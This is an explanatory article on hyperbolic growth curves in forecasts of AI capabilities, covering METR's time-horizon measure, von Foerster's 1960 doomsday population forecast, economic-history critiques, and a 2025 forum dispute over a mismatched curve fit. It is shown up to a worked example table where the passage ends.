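# Hyperbolic extrapolation in forecasts of AI capabilities, and its critics

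## Exponential, superexponential and hyperbolic growth

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence extrapolate a trend. The forecaster plots some measure of what AI systems can do against the systems' release dates, fits a curve and reads off when it will pass a level of interest, such as the ability to complete a month of a programmer's work. The curve is usually an exponential, on which the quantity doubles at regular intervals. A hyperbolic forecast uses a curve whose doubling times shrink so fast that it reaches infinity at a finite date.

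Researchers have long fitted hyperbolic curves to world population and economic output, and some forecasters now fit them to AI progress. Critics doubt that the data can distinguish a hyperbola from other curves. They also object that the choice of curve largely determines the forecast date before any data come in, and that real feedback loops run into delays. Following the dispute requires a little algebra and some familiarity with the time horizon, a measure of AI capabilities used by the evaluation organisation METR.

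### From doubling times to a finite date

In exponential growth, the time a quantity takes to double, called the doubling time, is constant, so no date on the curve is fundamentally different from any other. A quantity with a doubling time of 12 months grows fourfold in two years and about a thousandfold in ten.

Superexponential growth is any growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks by the same fraction at every step, called the shrinkage fraction α. If the first doubling takes 12 months and α is 0.5, the next doublings take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on. These times add up to 24 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The first five take 23¼ months and multiply the quantity by 32. Exponential growth with a constant doubling time of 12 months takes five years to grow that much, and reaches only a factor of 4 in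 two years.

A growth model's finite-time singularity, t*, is the date at which the model reaches infinity. Shrinking doubling times do not guarantee a singularity. If successive doublings take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on), their total duration grows without limit, so the model does not reach infinity at any finite date.

Growth models put the same idea into a differential equation:

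dA/dt = kA^p

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A is the quantity, dA/dt is its rate of change and k is a positive constant. The growth exponent p sets how strongly the rate of change depends on the level of A. At p = 1, doubling A doubles its rate of change. The solution is the exponential A = A0·e^(kt), where A0 is the starting value, and A doubles at a constant interval of about 0.69/k. At p = 2, doubling A quadruples its rate of change, so the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to A instead of staying constant. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) uses this property to distinguish hyperbolic from exponential growth.

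For any p above 1, separating the variables and integrating from time zero gives

A^(1 − p) = A0^(1 − p) − (p − 1)kt

The exponent 1 − p is negative, so the left side gets smaller as A gets larger and would be zero only for an infinite A. The right side falls in a straight line and does reach zero, at the time

t* = A0^(1 − p) / ((p − 1)k)

The finite date comes from nothing more than this. *Deterministic versus stochastic aspects of superexponential population growth models* (2016) has the same expression for the moment at which a modelled population explodes. Solving for A gives the standard form of the hyperbola, in which C is a constant:

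A = C/(t* − t)^q, with q = 1/(p − 1)

The shrinkage fraction follows too. In the solution above, A^(1 − p) is proportional to the time left until t*. A doubling of A multiplies A^(1 − p) by 2^(1 − p), which is less than 1, so each doubling leaves that share of the remaining time and uses up the rest:

α = 1 − 2^(1 − p)

The next doubling uses up the same share of a smaller remainder, which makes it shorter by the fraction α. And since the first doubling uses up a share α of the whole time to the singularity,

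t* = (first doubling time)/α

counted from the start of that doubling. Some forecasters, among them those behind the AI 2027 timeline model, work with α directly; others estimate p or q. The formulas translate one into another:

| Growth exponent p | q | α | t* if the first doubling takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | none | 0 | never |
| 1.152 | 6.6 | 0.1 | 120 months |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.29 | 41 months |
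| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 24 months |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 16 months |

The last formula does not include the level of A, so with α at 0.1 the singularity is ten times the first doubling time away, whether A starts at a minute or a day. Halving α to 0.05 moves the singularity to twenty times the first doubling time. A forecaster who can't decide between those two values is therefore uncertain by a factor of two about the time remaining until the singularity.

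### The curves on a logarithmic axis

Forecasters usually plot growing quantities on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples. On this axis, an exponential is a straight line and a hyperbola bends upward. The hyperbola's slope is proportional to 1/(t* − t), where t* is the date at which the quantity would become infinite. The slope therefore doubles each time the remaining time halves, and the curve is almost vertical close to t*.

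Far from t*, a hyperbola closely resembles an exponential. A hyperbola with α = 0.1 and a first doubling of 12 months reaches its singularity after ten years. After one year, it has doubled, as has an exponential with a constant doubling time of 12 months. After two years, the hyperbola has grown by a factor of 4.3 and the exponential by 4. The factors are 10.5 and 8 after three years, 96 and 32 after five, and 3.8 million and 512 after nine. A forecaster in the early years has data only from the period when the curves nearly coincide. The resemblance is even closer in practice, because anyone fitting an exponential will choose the doubling time that best matches the data, which need not be 12 months.

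Telling a hyperbola from other superexponential curves is harder still. *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation*, a study of runaway prices, compares a hyperbola with a double exponential, a curve whose exponent grows exponentially and which never reaches infinity. The two are practically indistinguishable until the time left before t* is about one time step in the model.

### METR's time horizon

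In several of the AI forecasts, A is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) introduced the measure in 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out a shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run much faster. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the tasks while being timed, and each task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks without such times.

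Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. Models succeed often on short tasks and seldom on long ones, and for each model Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the decline:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log L)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

L is the length of the task, and h and β come from the fit. When L equals h, the argument of σ is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and therefore how far the horizon at any other success rate is from h. A METR note from March 2026 gives the 80% horizon as h·(1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1. For the models in the original study, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, though both had doubled at about the same pace.

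A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which an AI system usually finishes several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across such tasks, and the rate on individual tasks varies widely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are also based on people new to the project, who can be much slower than those familiar with it. On a handful of real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work, and METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that rely on vision.

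The precision of the trend matters more for choosing between growth curves than the precision of any single horizon. METR's error bars on one model have typically been a factor of two in each direction, which is more than the gap between the two example curves above after four years. But the errors are correlated. A suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's measured horizon, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than the individual points. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, came to a similar view by carrying the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The check could not rule out that stronger professionals may have taken on the harder tasks, which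 would bias the doubling time.

The time-horizon scale itself poses a more awkward problem for curve fitting. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If models improved at a steady pace, their horizons would grow quickly through this range and more slowly after it. Doubling times would therefore shorten and then lengthen with no change in the underlying progress.

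METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the version of the suite it introduced in January 2026. Its next update, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), appeared that November and added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

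One of METR's own examples shows how the choice of curve affects a forecast. OpenAI's model o1 had a 50% horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one working month, 167 hours, is eight doublings away, and at a constant 218 days per doubling it arrives 4.8 years after o1's release. If METR had overstated o1's horizon by a factor of two, the date would slip by only 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years. If each doubling is instead 10% shorter than the last, starting from the same 218 days, the working month arrives modestly sooner, after 3.4 years, but every longer horizon, whether a working year or a working century, arrives within six years of o1's release.

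### Why forecasters expect doubling times to shrink

One reason is that doubling times have already shortened. Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of 207 days over 2019–2025 and saw signs of faster growth from 2024, but they had too few models to rule out noise. By late 2026 the usual figure, which Newsroom America repeats, was four months. A shorter doubling time does not by itself imply hyperbolic growth, because a trend that speeds up once and then holds its new pace is just one exponential followed by a faster one, with no singularity. Hyperbolic growth requires the doubling time to keep shortening at a regular rate.

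The other reason is a feedback loop that would make it continue. If AI systems do part of the work of AI research, a better system speeds up the making of its successor. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez describes the next model arriving sooner and taking over more of the work, so that the one after that arrives sooner still. There is now some evidence that this loop has begun. METR spent eleven weeks with internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and estimated that capabilities there were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that number very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public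 version. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Even at face value, the result is a single increase in speed, which makes the feedback more believable but does not establish the growth exponent.

### Singularities in the model and infinity in the world

Hardly anyone who uses these equations expects a capability to become infinite at a finite date, and the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working in the field does. They expect the curve to hold for a while and then fail, much as users of exponentials do. An exponential often turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, because some limiting effect that was negligible at first comes to dominate. A hyperbola can be useful in the same way, and because it climbs so steeply, it may cover a very wide range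 of capability even if it holds only for a short time. On this reading, something outside the model must take over before t*.

Researchers who use hyperbolas in other fields interpret them the same way. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette treat the singular date as the sign of a transition to a new regime. *Bubble, Critical Zone and the Crash of Royal Ahold* fits such a curve to a retailer's sales and treats the singular date as the end of an unsustainable pace, through a crash or perhaps a smooth landing.

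This defence is fair, but if the model fails somewhere before t*, the steep final section of the curve, which supplies many of the most striking dates, is also the least credible part. A forecaster who relies on that section needs an independent reason to think the curve holds that far.

The time horizon is unusual because it could become infinite without anything in the world being infinite. Kwa and colleagues note that an AI able to do every task a human expert can, at a given success rate, would by definition have an infinite horizon at that rate. If anyone builds such a system, the long-run trend must be faster than exponential, with its asymptote at the date of deployment. Ord compares the measure to the mean time between a machine's failures, which becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100%. An AI with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's suite at any length,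 but might still be poor at learning on the job or having new ideas.

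## Hyperbolic forecasts of population and economic output

In the best-known hyperbolic forecast, *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity late in 2026. The paper's full title gave the date as Friday 13 November, which was also Heinz von Foerster's birthday. That date has now passed, with the world population at about 8.3 billion. Researchers held a "Doomsday Conference" in a Vienna palace that day, as Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports.

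### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster worked at the University of Illinois on cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and Mora and Amiot were his students. They began with the growth rate per head, which is births minus deaths as a share of the population. Biologists usually assume that crowding lowers it. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, their growth slows and their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his students thought humans might be different, because people can communicate and form coalitions against natural hazards. A larger population would then be better at keeping its members alive, and its growth rate per head would rise with its size:

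dN/dt = a·N^(1 + 1/k)

N is the population, and a and k are constants to be estimated. This is the general growth equation with p = 1 + 1/k, and its solution is a hyperbola with q = k. The coalition argument supports only the direction of the effect. The three authors chose a power of N for simplicity and estimated the exponent from the data.

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that seemed to copy another. A least-squares fit gave

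N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The growth exponent p is therefore 2.01, and each doubling uses up about half the time left. The typical deviation from the data was 7%. The fit put an error of 5.5 years either way on the date.

Von Foerster and colleagues were confident in the extrapolation. By their reckoning, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the curve backwards for fun, which put the first human 200 billion years ago, before the universe began. To curb population growth, they proposed halving the birth rate, to just over two children per family.

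It is unclear how seriously they meant the forecast. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe the population would literally become infinite. But he defended the mathematics in letters to *Science* and, according to the historian MacEachern in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, never said he was joking.

### Thirty good years

The forecast did well at first. The table lists the years in which world population passed various milestones, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), alongside the 1960 formula's value for each year.

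| Year | Actual population | 1960 formula |
|---|---|---|
| about 1800 | 1 billion | 0.8 billion |
| 1927 | 2 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 1974 | 4 billion | 3.5 billion |
| 1987 | 5 billion | 4.7 billion |
| 2022 | 8 billion | 37 billion |

For decades there were more people than the formula predicted. *Papers on World Population*, by the systems scientist Umpleby, lists his 1987 *Science* article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The economist Javier Birchenall, whose essay for the anniversary is the subject of Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), says the hyperbola was more accurate in the 1960s and 1970s than conventional demographic projections, which were repeatedly too low. The demographer Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that events would prove the forecast unreliable in record time, according to The Week's *Why scientists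 in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), but he was wrong about the population totals by about thirty years.

Sources disagree about when the forecast failed. In SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), MacEachern puts it at around 1993, whereas *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s. Separating totals from growth rates resolves most of the disagreement. World population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). On the 1960 curve, the growth rate in any year is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the forecast date, which gives 1.6% in 1963, 2.3% in about 1984 and 14% in 2020. The real growth rate was therefore well above the curve's in 1963 but fell below it some time before 1984. The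 total stayed above the curve for longer because of the surplus from the years of faster growth. Anyone checking only the total would still have found the forecast accurate a quarter of a century after growth began to slow.

### Why growth slowed

Critics objected from the start that a population cannot double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. The objection is correct but hardly affects the forecast, because the doubling time on the 1960 curve does not fall to nine months until the middle of 2025, when the formula gives a population of 120 billion. The hyperbolic growth stopped sixty years before that, for reasons that had little to do with any physical limit of this kind.

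The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that von Foerster had misunderstood where population growth comes from. The population was growing because better nutrition, sanitation and medicine kept more children alive, not because people were having many more of them. Death rates can only fall so far, so this source of growth was bound to run out. Families then became smaller as parents saw most of their children survive, people moved to cities, contraception became available, and more women had an education and paid work. Demographers call this shift from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said that von Foerster had described population growth correctly just as the pattern was ending.

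The forecast by von Foerster and his students seems to have failed because its central assumption stopped being true, rather than because people heeded the warning. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, almost exactly the cut they called for. Some governments did act out of fear of overpopulation, China with its one-child policy and India with forced sterilisation. But birth rates fell almost everywhere, including in countries with no such policies, and Spears thinks they would probably have fallen without coercion.

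World population is still growing, at less than 1% a year. The United Nations projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*.

### A better fit would not have helped

When other researchers refitted the curve, small changes in the exponent moved the singularity by decades. Using data up to 2000, Johansen and Sornette estimated a date of 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and economic growth. When they fixed the date in advance at 2030, 2040 and 2050, the exponents q were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. A refit in *Hominid evolution* (2010) put the date at about 2040, and the page *End of the world in 2026?* notes that 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also looks reasonable. The original error of 5.5 years assumed that the equation was correct and measured only the scatter of the points around it. It was far too small even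 for the uncertainty about which hyperbola fits best, and it did not account for the possibility that growth would stop following any hyperbola.

The physicist Yakovenko (2025) did the most thorough refit in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. He plotted 1/N against time, which turns a hyperbola with q = 1 into a straight line that falls to zero. With data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, the line is straight only between about 1800 and 2000, and it reaches zero in 2030 when extended. After 2000, the data points bend away from it. The data before 1700 fit a much slower curve with a singularity in the year 3130. Growth became about four times as fast between these two periods, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

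This undermines the claim about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I. On the newer estimates, a forecaster in 1700 who fitted the best curve to all the data up to then would have predicted a singularity in the fourth millennium. Birchenall describes the opposite error, in which someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated the growth since the start of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Yakovenko replaced the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, but the world appears to have passed that number already.

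### Kremer's mechanism

The coalition argument did not include a mechanism by which a larger population raises its own growth rate. The economist Michael Kremer proposed one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Each person has some chance of coming up with a useful idea, and everyone can use an idea once it exists, so a larger population makes faster technological progress. Better technology then feeds more people, who have still more ideas.

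The simplest version of the model takes three steps. Output Y depends on the level of technology T and the number of people N, working a fixed amount of land:

Y = T·N^s, with s between 0 and 1

Because s is below 1, each additional worker adds less than the one before. The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus: whenever income per head rises above subsistence, population grows until income is back down. Y/N is therefore constant, which makes N^(1 − s) proportional to T. Finally, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people who might have ideas:

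(dT/dt)/T = gN

Since N^(1 − s) moves in proportion to T, 1 − s times the growth rate of population equals the growth rate of technology. Hence

dN/dt = (g/(1 − s))·N²

The growth exponent is exactly 2, close to the 2.01 that von Foerster and his students had found by fitting. Output is proportional to population in this model, so it also follows a hyperbola.

According to Ord's summary of the evidence, Kremer found that over the last million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. A curve through world totals can't show that more people produce more ideas, but Kremer also had a test that did not rely on one. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off several populations from one another. If his mechanism is right, the larger regions should have ended up with better technology and denser populations. By about 1500 the regions ranked in order of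 size on both measures, with Eurasia and Africa first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were so few regions and they also differed in climate, crops and animals, but it is better support than the 1960 curve had.

The same mechanism now appears with software in place of people. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) opens its analysis of automated AI research with von Foerster's date and names Kremer's model among its forerunners.

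### Roodman's random paths

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (David Roodman, 2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, adds chance to the hyperbolic model of growth. A smooth hyperbola leaves out plagues, wars and unusually prosperous centuries, and gives a single date at which output becomes infinite. Roodman modeled gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In his model, the growth rate tends to vary with a power of the economy's size, and random shocks push output up or down at every moment. These shocks have lasting effects, because an economy that shrinks in one century begins the next one smaller and so tends to grow more slowly.

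Von Foerster and his students measured how far each estimate was from a single curve. Roodman instead calculated how likely each observation was given the one before it, and chose the parameters that made the whole sequence most likely. His model allows exponential growth, but the best fit to a series from 10,000 BCE to 2019 was faster than exponential, and it gave a range of explosion dates with a median of 2047.

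Roodman took the 2047 result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, not as a prediction that output will become infinite that year. He also showed that when growth uses up natural resources, the same kind of model can end in collapse. He noted that during industrialisation output grew faster than his model would predict, and that in recent decades it grew more slowly. The model treats shocks as independent, so such long runs in one direction should be rare. These runs suggest that something other than chance was changing the growth rate. His spread of dates represents the uncertainty better than the 5.5 years given in 1960, but it too covers only chance events within the model and leaves out the possibility that the relation between size and growth has changed.

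### Garfinkel's objections

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel questioned whether the historical record supports a hyperbola. Much of the evidence for steady acceleration comes from periods when nobody counted people or measured output, and historians' figures for those periods are often little more than guesses.

For the year 1, the 1960 formula gives a world population of about 95 million and Yakovenko's curve gives about 190 million, while Johansen and Sornette put it at 300 million. Published estimates for 10,000 BCE range from about one million to ten million. If the population reached 300 million by the year 1, its average growth rate over the preceding ten thousand years was 0.034% a year starting from ten million, or 0.057% starting from one million. It then took more than 1,600 years to double to 600 million, a rate of at most 0.043% a year.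 Kremer's mechanism requires growth to have sped up considerably between those two periods, but whether it sped up or slowed down depends on which estimate for 10,000 BCE is right.

Garfinkel also argued that a hyperbola does not fit recent growth, for which the data are good. A hyperbola implies that growth should be fastest now, but the world economy grew at around 5% a year in the 1960s and has grown at nearer 3% since, even though it is now several times larger. Without the ancient figures and the recent decades, the case for a hyperbola rests mainly on the few centuries around the Industrial Revolution, which Garfinkel thought a one-time change could explain just as well. He concluded that economic history gives little reason to expect an economic explosion driven by AI, though he did not rule one out.

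### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed an alternative to hyperbolic growth in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He found that a sequence of a few exponentials fit two million years of world output well. Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, about every thousand years under farming, and every fifteen years or less under industry. In this model, the growth rate rises only during the two transitions.

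Hanson's reading also allows for a sudden acceleration. Each mode had grown more than a hundred times as fast as the one before, and each had expanded the economy by a factor of a few hundred before the next took over. If that pattern repeats, Hanson wrote, a new mode could begin within a century and double output in a matter of days. He called the suggestion weak, and it rests on only two transitions. His view differs from Roodman's in what evidence would count as a warning. On a hyperbola, growth speeds up visibly for a long time before it becomes extreme, whereas under Hanson's modes it can look steady until shortly before a jump. Forecasters face the same choice between smooth acceleration and a single step when they interpret data on AI.

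Yakovenko's refit, made for other reasons, partly supports both sides. The abrupt change around 1700 looks like the start of a new mode, and growth from 10,000 to 3000 BCE was close to exponential. But growth kept accelerating between 3000 BCE and 1700, which a single farming mode does not explain. The evidence for that acceleration, however, depends on the data that Garfinkel distrusts.

### The defenders' replies

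Defenders of the hyperbola answer that bad data make the curve less precise but do not hide the overall acceleration. World population once took more than 1,600 years to double, but it took only 47 to grow from two billion in 1927 to four billion in 1974, and no plausible correction to ancient figures would remove that difference. This establishes that growth accelerated enormously, which Hanson and Garfinkel accept, but not whether the acceleration was smooth.

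Defenders of the hyperbolic model also appeal to simplicity. Their model explains the whole record with one mechanism, whereas the rival account needs a separate cause for each growth mode and offers no way to predict when the next will begin. In a model with random shocks, the Industrial Revolution can be explained as a run of favorable shocks to a process that was already accelerating. Roodman's own finding of long runs of shocks in one direction weakens this argument, because a model that has to attribute both the Industrial Revolution and the later slowdown to luck loses much of its simplicity.

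Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) gives the best reply to the objection that growth has slowed since the 1960s. It argues that Kremer's mechanism explains both the long acceleration and its end. More output used to lead to more people, but this stopped with the demographic transition, so the theory predicts slower growth afterwards. The theory also implies that growth could accelerate again if something else took over the role of population.

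This reply is plausible, but it implies that the curve stopped describing the world some sixty years ago, so a date such as 2047 no longer follows from extending it. Roodman's series covers the periods before and after the link broke, and his median depends on treating them as one process. Anyone who accepts Davidson's explanation needs a separate forecast of when the link will be restored, based on evidence about automation rather than ancient population figures.

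### Restoring the loop

In Kremer's model, a larger population produces more ideas, and those ideas raise output, which supports a larger population. The demographic transition broke the link between output and population. In the Malthusian model, a richer population grows until it is poor again, but in the twentieth century richer people had fewer children, and the gains from new technology went into higher incomes instead. Kremer had allowed for this in a fuller version of his model, in which population growth rises with income among the poor and falls with income among the rich. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, an essay about von Foerster's equation, describes the result as the cancellation of the singularity. Machines made up for some of the lost growth, but they did not produce ideas. Alexander suggests that AI could do so, which would make it possible to turn money into researchers.

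Machine workers could produce the same hyperbolic growth as in Kremer's model under certain assumptions. Let L be the number of workers, human or machine, who produce both goods and ideas. Suppose that each machine worker costs a fixed amount of output per year, and that owners spend a fixed share of total output on these machines. Once machines greatly outnumber people, L is proportional to Y. Since Y = T·L^s, L^(1 − s) is proportional to T, just as N^(1 − s) was in Kremer's model. The cost of running a machine replaces a person's subsistence income. If the growth rate of technology is still proportional to the number of workers, L follows the same hyperbola, with a growth exponent of 2.

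Every assumption in that argument could fail. The growth rate of technology may not rise as fast as the number of workers, because later ideas tend to be harder to find than earlier ones. Ord notes that in Charles Jones's 1995 growth theory, this effect is strong enough that a constant population would not produce even exponential growth. The number of machine researchers would have to grow fast enough to more than offset this effect, and growth models of AI research are largely attempts to estimate whether it would.

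Machines would also have to take over nearly all the work. If the same number of people, working at their present speed, still had to do a tenth of the work on every new idea, progress could become at most ten times as fast, however many machines did the rest. That would be an enormous one-time increase in the growth rate, but it would not lead to a singularity.

The assumption about spending has the closest parallel in population history. Von Foerster's curve failed because parents who could afford more children chose to have fewer, not because food or land ran out. An automated loop would continue only if the machines' owners kept investing the same share of a rapidly growing output in more machines, and governments allowed it.

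## Hyperbolas fitted to METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons, the best-known series of AI capability data, begin in 2019 and include fewer than twenty models that were at the frontier when they came out, whereas von Foerster and his students had two thousand years of population estimates to fit. The series' doubling times have shortened, and in August 2025 one forecaster took the series as evidence for a singularity within months. Whether it follows a hyperbola depends mostly on the last few models, whose time horizons METR can hardly measure.

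### Shorter doubling times

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table shows part of the series. The last three rows include METR's March correction and come from METR's data file, as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
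| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours |

In January, METR's trend line had a doubling time of 196 days when fitted to all frontier models since 2019, 131 days when fitted to those released since 2023, and 89 days when fitted to those released since 2024. A hyperbola would produce shrinking doubling times like these, but so could a single increase in the growth rate, because the three windows overlap and all end on the same date. Suppose a quantity doubles every 8 months from the start of 2019 to the end of 2023, then every 3 months for the next two years.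 Its average doubling time is 5.4 months from the start of 2019, 3.8 months from the start of 2023, and 3 months from the start of 2024.

*METR Time Horizons* interprets the series since 2024 as a single exponential, faster than before, with horizons growing about tenfold a year. It warns that the faster pace could be an artifact of the tasks METR chose.

Comparing doubling times over periods that do not overlap is a better test. If the horizon follows a hyperbola, its doubling time should fall linearly to zero at t*. In the table, the horizon less than doubled in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It then doubled about every 80 days up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about every 100 days from there to Mythos Preview. This pattern is closer to a one-time speed-up than to steady acceleration. The test is weak, though, because a twofold error in one horizon could change the 80-day figure to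 anything between about 60 and 110 days.

Some of the shortening comes from the tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time was 109 days instead of 89 since 2024, and 165 days instead of 131 since 2023. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. Fithian's finding that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes could also explain part of the speedup in 2024, when frontier models passed through that range, but not all of it, because horizons kept growing at nearly the same pace afterward.

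The March 2026 correction removed a statistical penalty that had flattened each model's curve of success against task length. According to METR, this cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. Metavert now puts the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. That is almost the same as in January, although the window now includes several newer models. If the doubling time had kept shrinking, the estimate should have fallen, but the correction pushed it up and may have hidden some of the change.

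Kinniment and colleagues did not find a shift towards hyperbolic growth in their November 2026 update either. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models remained weaker at work that requires judgment, and METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations that models had designed for them useful.

### The exchange of August 2025

In its original study, METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, according to METR's page on the measure. In August 2025, after METR had added GPT-5, the user Valentin2026 reported on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, that a hyperbola fitted better than an exponential.

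Valentin2026 drew an analogy with physical quantities that grow as a power of the distance to a critical point and become infinite there. He fitted H = C/(t* − t)^q, where H is the time horizon and t* is the date when it becomes infinite, and tried several values of q. Even with q = 1, the mean squared error was a third of that of an exponential fit. The date t* depended heavily on q, falling in November 2025 for q = 1, May 2026 for q = 2, 15 November 2026 for q = 3 and December 2027 for q = 5. He noticed that the date for q = 3 almost matched von Foerster's. He expected only systems able to do any task that a professional software engineer can, not a self-improving AI or the end of the world.

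The fit kept improving as q rose to 40, but Valentin2026 stopped at q = 3, partly because such exponents are usually close to 1 in physics. Valentin also assumed that a model able to do month-long tasks would be within a few months of doing tasks of any length. He attributed this idea to METR's Nikola Jurkovic, who replied that he had not meant it. The improvement up to q = 40 should have been a warning, because a hyperbola approaches an exponential as q grows, and the best-fitting hyperbola was the one closest to an exponential. At q = 40, each doubling is only 1.7% shorter than the one before, compared with 21% at q = 3.

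Another user, gjm, read the code and found that Valentin2026 had fitted the two kinds of curve differently. The code fitted the hyperbola by minimising squared errors in the horizons themselves and the exponential by minimising squared errors in their logarithms. It then scored both curves by their errors in the horizons themselves. Either scale is legitimate, but only the hyperbola had been fitted on the scale used for scoring.

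A made-up example with three models, released a year apart, shows how much this matters. Their horizons are 1, 10 and 200 minutes.

| Curve | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Sum of squared errors in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola with q = 1, fitted to minutes | 4.2 | 8.3 | 200 | 13 |
| Exponential, fitted to logarithms | 0.9 | 12.6 | 178 | 480 |
| Exponential, fitted to minutes | 0.5 | 10 | 200 | 0.25 |

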